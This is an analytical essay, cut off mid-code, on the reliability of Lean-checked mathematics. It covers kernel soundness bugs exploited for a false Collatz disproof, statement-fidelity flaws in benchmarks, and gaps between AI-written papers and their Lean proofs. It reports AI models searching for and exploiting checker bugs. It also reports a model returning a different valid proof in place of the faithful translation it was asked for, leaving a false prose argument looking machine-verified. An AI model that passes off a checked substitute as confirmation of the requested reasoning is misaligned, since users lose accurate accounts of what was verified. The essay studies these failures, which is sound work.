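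In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Nobody has ever found an exception. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

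de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what happened. Lean's kernel omitted a check that it should have made. Nanoda did make that check, but had an unrelated mistake of its own, and the false proof exploited both. Nanoda's author had fixed that mistake about a week before anyone reported the bug in Lean, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

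On July 28, three days after Kumar published the Collatz disproof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the bug to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The same trick would have made Lean accept both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation. De Moura's team had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report, and Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced the repaired version the same day.

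Ordinary proof writing could not have triggered the bug, because other parts of Lean would have stopped the faulty input before it reached the kernel. De Moura rejected suggestions to make those parts stricter, because someone who sets out to deceive can bypass them and the kernel has to catch bad input by itself.

Unlike the earlier check with its 10% error rate, a kernel with a soundness bug rejects practically every false proof from people who don't know about the bug, but someone who does can make it accept anything. So its good record with honest users is weak evidence that a proof is correct if the proof comes from a system that might look for bugs.

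AI models have become good at that. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shortly before the Collatz disproof. The bug did not affect people who checked proofs with comparator. After the disproof, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to search the kernel for more mistakes. The first search found several, and nanoda caught them all.

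By mid-September Selsam had reported three more ways to prove a contradiction, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). Nanoda would have caught two but contained the same mistake that allowed the third. Lean's developers fixed all three and added further safeguards.

Those were deliberate searches. Joachim Breitner, the Lean developer behind con-leche, is less worried that a model will cheat on its own initiative. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. This is somewhat reassuring, but a person who wanted a false theorem accepted could ask an agent to do so.

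### More kernels or smaller ones?

De Moura argued that the Collatz case supported the use of independent kernels, because the disproof needed two different bugs in two programs. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He compared using a second kernel to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, after a breakdown, that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that the main kernel missed, and in the Collatz case nanoda had missed the error too.

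Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the mistakes from Selsam's first search. This weakens Paulson's objection but doesn't fully answer it, because people found those mistakes by looking for them, and no false theorem was in circulation for nanoda to expose. The September results seem to me better evidence for running more than two kernels, because Lean's developers believe lean4lean did not have the mistake that Lean's kernel and nanoda shared.

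The number of kernels matters less than how independently people wrote them. For example, Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its author had carried over the relevant part from the official kernel.

Paulson would rather put less in the kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated kinds of definition, and the Collatz bug was in one of those rules. In Isabelle and its relatives, programmers build such definitions outside the kernel from a few basic principles, so a mistake in building them cannot produce a contradiction. This is tedious. Paulson also admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs, though few.

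The two designs also differ in what they produce. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains that in Isabelle's tradition, a program can obtain a theorem only by calling a small set of trusted functions. Lean instead produces a proof object that another program can check later. Paulson objects to the memory such proofs take up, and the exported proof for the Riemann hypothesis fills 62 gigabytes. But people could run that proof through half a dozen kernels within days only because it had been exported.

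Lean's developers have since begun simplifying the kernel's rules. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, announced that Lean now comes with four additional kernels, which users can run with one command. The four are nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, and the last two have proofs of their own.

Claude wrote con-leche and the proof that it is sound, under Breitner's close supervision. According to that proof, everything con-leche accepts is true in a mathematical model built from sets, so no contradiction can get through if set theory is consistent. The proof covers programming mistakes in the checker and flaws in Lean's logic, but not the software that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A bug in Lean's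 compiler is unlikely to also exist in Rust's.

This assurance is circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. If that proof depended on an undiscovered bug in the official kernel, it would not establish that con-leche is sound. This seems unlikely, since all the known bugs needed specially constructed input and the code is public. De Moura also expected the proof for lean4lean, which Carneiro began years earlier, to be finished within a few months.

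Users still have to trust the comparison tool, the sandbox and the computer. Above all, they have to trust that the statement in the challenge file means the same thing as the original question, because extra kernels don't check this.

### When the proof is too big to check

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. Nobody doubted the theorem, which Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor proved in the 1990s, and Xena's *FLT* (2026) notes that the code follows a 1995 account of their argument. The open question was whether the code proved the theorem. Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine it, but his machine soon ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not vouch for anything until he saw the code compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the code compiled.

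Buzzard had to borrow the computer from the company whose work he was checking. Most readers could not compile the proof at all and would have to rely on the word of someone who had. This is awkward because the appeal of proof checking is that anyone can repeat the check.

Proofs are also getting longer. In October, de Moura knew of one project with more than 50 million lines and of plans for libraries with over a billion. He warned that the existing way of running external kernels does not scale to such sizes.

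Checking a proof can take much less time than compiling it, because compiling also repeats the automated searches that found the steps. Sutherland published the exported Riemann proof so that others could skip the compilation. Con-leche checked it in just over three minutes, using about 50 gigabytes of memory and 64 processor threads, and nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 threads. These runs need a more powerful machine than a typical laptop, but people can rent one by the hour.

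A shorter proof helps too. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the Riemann proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein ran it through Lean's comparison tool with all the kernels Lean supplies. After five hours, all of them had accepted it.

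## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A proof can pass every kernel and still answer the wrong question, because a kernel never receives the original question in English. *Statement fidelity* means that a formal statement, read with all the definitions it uses, has the same meaning as the original question. Whether a statement has this fidelity is the only one of Buzzard's four questions that needs an expert.

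According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's post on Xena gives a formal version that looks right but isn't. With different letters, it is:

```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

In Lean, ℕ stands for the whole numbers, including 0. If x, y and z are all 0 and n is 3, then 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because compiling a statement only checks that it is well formed. To fix it, the author has to add the condition that x, y and z are greater than 0.

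This mistake does little harm to someone who wants a proof, since no proof will compile. But a chatbot asked to prove or disprove the statement could return a valid disproof, and a reader who trusted the label would think Fermat's Last Theorem was false. Mistakes that leave a statement true but easier to prove are harder to notice.

### Ways to miss the question

Some mismatches come from Lean's convention of giving every expression a value, even where ordinary mathematics has none. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that 2/0 is 0 in Lean, and so is 2 − 3 if the author has declared the numbers as natural numbers (ℕ). A formula that looks right can therefore mean something else in Lean.

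The order of "for every" and "there is" can also change what a statement means. "Everyone has a birthday" is true, but "there is a day that is everyone's birthday" is not. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, take a mathematical example from a 2017 note by Scharf. In the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, the theorem says that spheres can fill a ball of radius r with density at most π/√18 + c/r. The intended statement has one constant c for all arrangements of spheres, but the proved one allows a different c for each.

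The proved version still gives the familiar result that the density in the limit is at most π/√18, or about 74%, because c/r shrinks toward zero for any single arrangement as the ball grows. The proved version doesn't give a common rate at which all arrangements approach the limit. Hales had openly chosen to formalize a statement about finite containers, so readers have to take the limit outside the proof assistant.

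Authors may also define a standard term themselves instead of importing the library's definition. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper with Lean code, warns that such a definition can be so strict that no object satisfies it. Any statement about all such objects is then true simply because none exist.

A more subtle problem is a formal statement that covers fewer cases than intended. Lean sorts its objects into size classes called universes, and one of OpenAI's formal statements defines a property of groups by testing each group only against spaces in its own universe. Testing against fewer spaces might make the property easier to satisfy. Kallel and El Louadi don't call this a defect, because the missing spaces may make no difference, but only a specialist can tell whether they do.

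Contradictory assumptions make a theorem *vacuous*. Its proof is worthless because anything follows from a contradiction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a case in CombiBench, a set of counting problems for AI provers. The formal version of one problem assumed that N was the smallest period of a sequence, meaning that no smaller number was a period. But every sequence repeats after zero steps, so 0 always counted as a smaller period. No sequence could meet the assumption, so a trivial proof was enough.

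Finally, the code may prove a lesser theorem than the paper's main one. Of the 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's October 2026 release, Buzzard counts around 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers the corollary impressive in itself. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main result, but a reader who sees only that the paper comes with Lean code could easily assume so.

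Checking many theorems doesn't help if they are the wrong ones. *ProofVMM* (2026), which audits Lean proofs, describes a submission to a public platform with 21 auxiliary theorems that the kernel had accepted. None of them supported the target theorem, and the construction behind the submission relied on five unproved assumptions.

### How common the mismatches are

ProofNet is a set of undergraduate mathematics problems with formal versions, which researchers use to test AI provers. *Ground False*, an audit of 367 of these formal statements, found that 104 were false, like the Fermat example. Another 100 were not false but didn't match the original problem, so 56% were faulty in total.

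The Chinese journalist 梦晨 (2026) reported a much larger figure in an article on the dispute over Connes's conjecture, described below, titled *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关”*. It said that an audit of five Lean benchmarks had produced 4,833 findings, all of which had passed machine verification, and that humans then exposed the errors by constructing counterexamples.

Programs produced the 4,833 findings that Ammanamanchi and colleagues report, and most are warnings rather than confirmed faults. For example, a program issues a warning if a formula contains a division and the program can't prove automatically that the divisor isn't zero. Most of the statements were problems still waiting for a proof, so the kernel had not accepted them as theorems. The audit also covered 13 overlapping versions of the five benchmarks, so one flaw can count several times. Mechanical checks confirmed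 a fault in only 398 findings, and half of those were axioms in a single benchmark.

The smaller figure doesn't mean the other statements were fine. In the original ProofNet, the programs could confirm only five faults among 371 statements, whereas *Ground False* judged 204 of its 367 unfaithful. Most mismatches apparently contain nothing that a simple program can prove wrong.

Faulty statements can make an AI prover look worse as well as better. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected by hand 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two provers had solved none of the originals. One solved three of the corrected versions, and the other solved two.

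### Ten proofs and 218 definitions

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published ten new results, most of them on problems that had been open for decades. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model that found the arguments also formalized them in Lean. OpenAI put the formal statements in separate files so that people could read them without the proofs.

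Kallel and El Louadi measured 20.6 megabytes of proofs and 55.6 kilobytes of statements in the files, a ratio of 379 to 1. Someone who trusts the kernel can therefore skip the proofs, which make up more than 99.7% of the text.

The remaining text is difficult, however, with 38 theorem statements and 218 definitions written for the purpose. One result, about the hardness of a problem used in cryptography, has 40 definitions, including its own version of a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer). The reader has to compare every definition with the usual meaning of the term. OpenAI's records label the whole set "agent-reviewed", which suggests that no human specialist had checked the statements, although Kallel and El Louadi note that it doesn't prove this.

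### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

One of the ten results concerns groups, which are collections of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians can build a larger structure called a von Neumann algebra from any group, and two different groups sometimes give the same algebra. Around 1980 Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens if the group meets two conditions. The first, *ICC*, requires that every operation except the identity belong to an infinite class of closely related operations. The second, *property (T)*, is a form of rigidity. OpenAI's model constructed different groups that meet both conditions and give the same algebra, so the conjecture is false if the construction is right.

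A critique appeared within a day under the name J. L. Nielsen. 梦晨 reported that Nielsen had traced 37,000 lines of code and concluded that one of the groups met neither condition. Nielsen had not independently checked whether a second group was ICC, and conceded that the code might prove it was. The critique also came with Lean code, which its abstract describes as free of errors and of `sorry`. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) was still sharing that abstract in mid-September.

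Both sides therefore had Lean code that compiled without gaps. They could not both be right about the same groups, so unless a kernel had failed, at least one side's code did not mean what its author thought.

Kallel and El Louadi report that a mathematician at OpenAI soon rebutted the critique in public and that other commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. The institution named on the critique seemed to exist only as a website, and the text looked machine-generated. Some people asked language models to settle who was right. Kallel and El Louadi took no side, and at the end of August they knew of no specialist who had read the 223 lines of OpenAI's formal statement and publicly explained what they meant.

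They established that the statement explicitly requires the groups to be ICC and defines the term in the standard way, but they still treat it as open whether the lemmas about ICC apply to the groups in the construction. That seems too cautious, because the kernel would have rejected the proof if a lemma did not apply to the object it was used on. It is more reasonable to doubt the definitions of property (T) and of the algebra, since the kernel can't compare them with what Connes meant.

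Other work has also refuted the conjecture. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, gives a counterexample with different groups, which GPT-5.6 Sol largely found and Zhou then checked. Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups as satisfying both conditions. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, on Anthropic's website, gives a further counterexample, and the reference site MathWorld treats OpenAI's groups as valid. A non-expert can now be confident that Connes's conjecture is false. However, none of these sources audits OpenAI's formal statement, so they support the claim but don't show that the Lean code expresses it correctly.

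### Fetzer's regress

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no tool will ever be able to certify statement fidelity. They adapt an argument that the philosopher James Fetzer made in 1988 about computer programs. Fetzer's point was that a formal proof relates formal objects to each other and cannot establish how a physical machine will behave. Applied to mathematics, the argument runs as follows:

1. A mechanical check can only compare one formal object with another.
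2. The original question is not a formal object. Its meaning depends on how mathematicians use the words in papers, seminars and examples.
3. To compare the formal statement with the question mechanically, someone therefore has to write a second formal version of the question.
4. Whether the second version means the same as the question is the original problem again.
5. A third version would only repeat the problem, so at some point a person has to judge, without a formal check, that a formal text means what someone asked.

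The first premise is true of kernels but not of all software. A language model can compare the English question with the Lean code directly, without a second formal version. Neither its verdict nor a specialist's is a proof. The argument shows that nobody can prove that the code matches the question, but Kallel and El Louadi go further and conclude that only a human can judge whether it does.

The argument also doesn't settle how hard the final judgment has to be. It may be hard to tell whether a page of code correctly defines a prime number, but anyone who knows what a prime is can see that the definition should include 7 and exclude 8. The practical replies to Fetzer all try to replace a hard judgment with easier ones, or with one that experts have already made.

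### Making the judgment easier

Shared libraries do the latter, as Mathlib did for the Riemann hypothesis. But new research often needs terms that Mathlib lacks. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

Authors can test a definition by proving small theorems that should hold if it is right. For a definition of "even", they might prove that 4 is even and 7 is not. Proving that 4 is even also rules out a definition that nothing satisfies. These theorems must be formalized faithfully too, but a reader can judge "7 is not even" much more easily than a general definition.

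The Lebrun–Salamon paper describes a more aggressive test. Its proof covered quaternionic dimensions up to 14 and assumed formal versions of several published results. An agent running GPT-6 Astra spent several hours trying to prove the case of dimension 15, which the authors believed to be out of reach, or to refute one of these formal versions. Success at either would have suggested a mistake in the definitions or assumptions. The authors then removed the assumptions one at a time by proving them in Lean.

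A computer can test the formal statement of a formula by trying some numbers. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, did this while translating a standard reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. Their program reads the formal statement, picks points from its domain and compares the two sides. One formula in the reference work is Γ(s)Γ(1 − s) = π/sin(πs), where Γ extends the factorial to numbers such as 1/2. At s = 1/2 both sides equal π, so a version with a wrong sign would fail there.

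They also check for vacuous theorems. Once a proof exists, a program replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tries to compile the same proof again. If it still compiles, the proof works for any conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other.

This caught an error in a theorem about the zeros of a function called the Fresnel integral. The reference work lists the zeros in order of absolute value, but the Lean version assumed they could all be listed in order of real part. That is impossible, because some zeros have real parts as close to 0 as you like, so none of them can come first. The proof had compiled, and every other method in the comparison had accepted the statement as faithful.

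Mei and Douglas combined the two checks with language models that compared each formal statement with its source, partly by having one model translate the Lean code back into English without seeing the original. They compared this combination with a single judgment by GPT-5.5 on statements whose correctness people had already labeled:

| Test set | Method | Wrong statements accepted | Correct statements flagged |
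|---|---|---|---|
| Their own library | Combined checks | 5 of 289 | 82 of 182 |
| Their own library | GPT-5.5 alone | 28 of 289 | 32 of 182 |
| ProofNet | Combined checks | 14 of 204 | 24 of 163 |
| ProofNet | GPT-5.5 alone | 26 of 204 | 13 of 163 |

The combination cut false acceptance to less than a fifth on the first set, but it also flagged nearly half of the correct statements. The first set favored it somewhat, because many of the wrong statements were past errors from the same project or imitations of them. False acceptance fell by nearly half on ProofNet, which is the fairer test. The placeholder test could not contribute to that result because the ProofNet statements had no proofs.

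Trying numbers tests whether a formal statement is true, not whether it matches its source. In one case the program found a counterexample to a formal statement that matched its source exactly, and the error was in the source. The program can also miss a statement that doesn't match its source. If the formal version covers too few numbers, every number the program tries will confirm it, which Mei and Douglas name as a common failure.

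A difficult proof can be evidence that its formal statement says what was meant. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition accidentally described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof would compile.

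This reasoning works only for mistakes that make a theorem false or harder to prove. A statement that is too weak is easier to prove, and an AI prover may find the easy proof. Harmonic's system Aristotle solved Problem 124 from the Erdős collection on its own, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that the formal version was weaker than what Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof. A surprisingly short proof of a famous problem is therefore a reason to recheck the formal statement.

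### What a non-expert can do

A reader who doesn't know Lean can first ask for the formal statement alone, with each part explained in English, and compare it with the paper's main theorem. In a case like Lech's conjecture, the label "Corollary 5.4" would be enough to show that the two differ. The reader can also ask which definitions come from Mathlib and which the author wrote. A program can extract that list, so the reader doesn't have to rely on the author's memory. If every term comes from the library and the statement is older than the proof, as with the Riemann hypothesis, much less can go wrong.

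The reader can then ask an AI model to test the statement by trying 0 and other extreme values, looking for a contradiction in the assumptions, or looking for a much shorter proof. The model doesn't have to be trustworthy, because Lean can check any counterexample or contradiction it finds. If it finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the statement says what was meant, because the automatic programs could confirm few of ProofNet's mismatches.

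New definitions in an advanced subject still need a specialist to check them. Kallel and El Louadi estimate that the right person could read OpenAI's 223 lines on Connes's conjecture in an afternoon but would need days to certify them, and few people know both Lean and von Neumann algebras. Specialists can be quick when they take an interest. In May 2026, on the day OpenAI announced another result, a counterexample to an Erdős conjecture about distances between points, five mathematicians published a shorter, human-checked version. Kallel and El Louadi want journals to require that someone qualified read each formal statement and to publish that person's name, which a non-expert can already ask for.

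The reader of the gravity pages has a harder problem. A chatbot could write the equations in Lean and prove that one follows from another, but someone who knows physics would still have to judge whether the equations describe gravity. This is close to Fetzer's original case, where the thing outside the proof was a physical machine.

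## Whether a checked proof confirms the written explanation

If a specialist has confirmed that a formal statement matches what its author meant, and several kernels have accepted the proof, then the claim is true. But an AI system usually also writes a paper in ordinary prose, which is the explanation people read. The kernels check only the Lean code, so the paper can contain a wrong step, or be wrong throughout, even when the Lean proof is valid.

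*Autoformalization* is the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematical writing into a proof assistant's language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that people use the word for two tasks. In the first, the AI receives a correct formal statement along with a prose proof, and it succeeds if the proof assistant Lean accepts any proof of the statement. In the second, it must translate the text itself, preserving the meaning of every definition, lemma and argument. Only a faithful translation of the whole text would test the written argument, but someone who says that a proof "is checked in Lean" may mean only that Lean accepted some proof of the statement.

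### A wrong factorization with a valid Lean proof

The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Bastounis and colleagues wrote a prose proof of this that relies on factoring the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and on both factors being nonnegative. Both steps are wrong. At x = 0 the expression equals 1 but the product equals −1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1.

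They gave this proof to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultra and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model instead returned a proof with the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)², whose factors really are nonnegative, and Lean accepted it. The prose proof was still wrong. Like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, it reaches a true result by invalid reasoning, but a user can now point to a machine check that seems to support that reasoning.

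The prose can also be correct even though Lean checked a different argument. Another of their examples concerns symmetric matrices, which stay the same when you reflect them across the diagonal. If you multiply such a matrix by itself, the diagonal entries of the result never add up to less than zero. For (1 2; 2 3) the result is (5 8; 8 13), and the diagonal adds up to 18. The prose proof changes coordinates so that only the diagonal entries remain, then adds their squares. The model's Lean proof is also correct, but it skips the change of coordinates and adds the squares of all the original entries, here 1 + 4 + 4 + 9.

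These substitutions happen because the AI writes a proof, runs Lean, and revises the proof until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the proof establishes the statement, but nothing compares the proof with the written explanation. If the explanation contains a false step, a faithful translation of it will never pass, so the AI can succeed only by finding a different proof.

A correct formal proof removes one reason to distrust the prose proof, because it shows that the claim is true, and any proof of a false claim contains a mistake. Bastounis and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that the formal proof's correctness is no evidence that the prose proof is correct. A Lean proof that followed the prose lemma by lemma would be much stronger evidence, but the user would have to know that it did, and Lean's acceptance of the proof doesn't show this.

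OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers in its October 2026 release because of a sign error, and according to Xena, none of the three came with Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalog of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The formalized results are safer, but their papers may not be, because an AI model that met a wrong sign while writing the Lean proof could have corrected it there and left it in the paper.

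### Four derivatives in the paper, five in Lean

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow. In 2026 OpenAI proved that their solutions can blow up in finite time, meaning that a smooth flow can break down. It published a long paper, along with Lean code that it described as formalizing the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues closely compared the paper with the code in two places and found differences in both places.

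One difference between the paper and the Lean proof is in an estimate about a function F. The proof has to undo a certain kind of derivative, and the estimate limits how rough the result can be. To control the first m derivatives of the result, the paper requires bounds on the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The corresponding Lean theorem requires bounds on the first m + 5, so it is weaker.

The Lean proof needs one more derivative than the paper because it adds up a series differently. Both proofs split F into waves, one for each point of a two-dimensional grid. Each additional derivative of F that you control makes the waves for distant grid points smaller by one more power of their distance from the center. Undoing the derivative removes one power, so the paper's four extra derivatives leave three, which is enough because such a sum converges for any power above two. The Lean proof uses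 a lemma that needs four powers, so it has to start with five.

By this arithmetic, the paper's estimate looks correct, and the Lean version requires one more derivative than it needs. The functions in the Lean theorem have derivatives of every order, so the extra one is always available. But Lean has not checked the paper's sharper estimate, so a reader who wanted to use that estimate elsewhere could not cite the Lean code for it.

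The other difference is larger. At one point the proof has to show that two solutions of the same problem are equal. It does this by bounding the effect of pressure within a distance that grows with a number R. Let B measure the size of the difference between the two velocities in that region, and A how quickly this difference varies from place to place. With C as a constant, the bounds are:

```
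Paper:  (C/R) · [ (B + 1)·B^(1/2) + R^(-3/4)·B^(3/4) ]
Lean:   C · [ (B^(1/2) + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(-7/4)·B^(3/4) ]
```

The last terms agree once you multiply out the 1/R, but the other terms don't, and A appears only in the Lean version. The Lean proof splits the expression differently and relies on different inequalities. The paper cites a published theorem, while the Lean proof uses an easier related one. The AI may have taken this route to avoid formalizing the harder theorem. The Lean bound is also stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the paper's holds only at almost every moment.

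The paper's bound is true if the two solutions are equal, because then their difference is zero and so are both sides. But the proof is meant to show that the solutions are equal, so assuming this to justify the bound would be circular. The bound can therefore be true while the paper's reason for it remains unchecked.

Bastounis and colleagues say they are not claiming any error in OpenAI's paper. They expect to find many more mismatches in its companion paper on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but they have examined it only briefly. Their two examples show that the Lean code does not check the Navier–Stokes paper line by line, but are weak evidence that anything in the paper is wrong.

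After the researchers told GPT-6 Astra Ultra which passage worried them, it described each mismatch in a little over three minutes. The researchers then traced the code by hand, which they call delicate and very time-consuming. A non-expert could ask a model for the same kind of list. False alarms are likely because the model is being asked to find something, but some differences are easy to confirm, such as a 4 in one text where the other has a 5.

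### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. The argument uses polynomial equations in at least ten unknowns, one of which is n:

1. A textbook author picks an equation from a list of all such equations. The author defines N as the smallest whole number n for which the equation has no solution in whole numbers.
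2. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.
3. The algebra is trivial. But if the equation has a solution for every n, then N does not exist, and neither does r. A faithful translator would have to refuse.
4. No program can determine for every equation on the list whether N exists. This would remain true even if the program could consult a device that knew which programs eventually stop.
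5. So no program can always respond with either a faithful translation or a justified refusal.

The simpler equation x + y − n = 0 shows what goes wrong in practice. It has a solution for every n, because you can always choose x = n and y = 0. But Lean's operation for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a translation that uses it gets N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean confirms that 4 = 4. Lean has therefore accepted a translation of a sentence about a number that doesn't exist.

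Bastounis and colleagues construct even harder versions of the problem, with no upper limit on difficulty, so they describe faithful autoformalization as "harder than any computational problem". Their mathematics supports this only for a translator that must always give an answer. They acknowledge that the theorem does not apply to one that can say "I don't know".

The theorem also covers every equation on an infinite list, including ones that no author would use. Someone who defines a number in a real paper normally shows that it exists, and a translator then only has to translate that argument. Similarly, no program can determine for every program whether it stops, but programmers often prove that particular programs do. A translator that was unsure could write "suppose N exists" into the Lean statement, where a reader would see the assumption.

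Human readers have the same difficulty with the textbook's sentence. Nobody has a method that can decide in every case whether N exists, so a human referee would also have to guess, ask the author or give up. Bastounis and colleagues want papers like OpenAI's to go through ordinary peer review, but if the theorem were a good reason to distrust AI translation of ordinary papers, it would be an equally good reason to distrust the referees.

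The theorem doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches either, because "four derivatives" is not ambiguous. The simpler explanation is that Lean accepted the proof with five, so the AI had no reason to keep trying with four. A company could address this by requiring the Lean proof to follow the paper, or by publishing a list of where the two differ.

A failure in practice is more worrying than the theorem. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. One of them, Jack McCarthy, looked at a book for which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalized, and he found no formalized statement without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI systems.

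### A disproof by another route

In early December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, one of the best-known problems in the study of shapes. The conjecture concerns the four-dimensional analogue of the ordinary sphere, which is a two-dimensional surface. Two spaces have the same topology if you can match their points one to one so that the matching is continuous in both directions. They are smoothly the same if some such matching also has derivatives of every order in both directions, a stricter condition. For example, y = x³ matches the number line with itself continuously in both directions, but the reverse matching, the cube root, has no finite derivative at zero. The conjecture said that every smooth space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is smoothly the same as that sphere. One *exotic* sphere, which has the same topology but no smooth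 matching, is enough to refute it.

OpenAI released six papers and a Lean proof. In the main paper, the argument that exotic spheres exist relies on Khovanov homology, a tool from the study of knots. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof instead counts *monopoles*, solutions of certain equations from physics, and uses the count to rule out a smooth matching for one space. A public build report shows that Lean accepted the proof with only its standard axioms and no missing steps.

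So the conjecture is false, but Lean has not checked the main paper's explanation of why, or the papers' further claims, such as that there are infinitely many exotic spheres. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, reports that the six papers run to about 465 pages and that one deals with monopole counts. That paper is presumably closer to the Lean proof, but OpenAI says the formal proof takes a different route from the accompanying papers, so a reader shouldn't assume that the steps match.

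The mathematician Kim Morrison helped develop the theory behind the Khovanov argument before working on Lean. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison welcomes the result and jokes that the Khovanov argument may be nonsense, since nobody has a Lean proof of it yet. Morrison has started a public project to write one. If it succeeds, it will show that the explanation using knots works too, though it will add nothing to what is known about the conjecture itself.

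### Getting an explanation back from the code

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis presented the opposite problem, because it came with almost no prose to compare it with. Within a day of the announcement, Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to the argument, written with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. A second version, posted a day later, had 265 pages. The guide is meant to explain the proof in the language of classical number theory, for the zeta function alone.

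The guide derives the hypothesis from two estimates and one main inequality, which bounds a weighted sum over powers of primes. It proves the two estimates from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical terms but proves none of them outright, so the guide does not prove the inequality itself. It works through the simplest case in full and lists what remains to be written.

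These gaps do not cast doubt on the Riemann hypothesis, since the Lean proof does not depend on the guide. But someone who followed all 265 pages would understand why the hypothesis follows from thirteen other statements, and would still have to take those on trust. The kernels also do not check the guide's prose, so one of the thirteen statements could be slightly wrong as written without affecting the Lean proof.

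Shortening the code is only a limited help. Sernau and colleagues made an edition of the shortened Riemann proof for people to read, and it still has about 300,000 lines.

An AI model could translate the Lean proof back into English for comparison with the paper. Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody then has to check both that the new English text matches the code and that its reasoning matches the paper's. They are right if the aim is to test the original paper. A reader who only wants a correct explanation could use the new text instead of the paper, but somebody would still have to check that it matches the code, which no kernel can do.

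A more promising method ties each step of the prose to a step in the code. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built for students. An AI model translates a written proof into Lean and is instructed to keep the same order and variable names and to state each intermediate result explicitly. Another model links each written step to its Lean counterpart. The system then runs the Lean proof on numbers the reader chooses.

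One of their examples is the theorem that x² − 1 is not prime for any whole number x above 2. This is true because x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1), and both factors are bigger than 1 when x is above 2. If the reader moves a slider to x = 2, the system shows that x² − 1 is 3, which is prime, and marks the steps of the proof that fail.

Explicit steps would also have exposed the wrong factorization. A translator that had to begin with the prose proof's own first step would have written something like this:

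```
have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) * (x + 1)^2 := by ring
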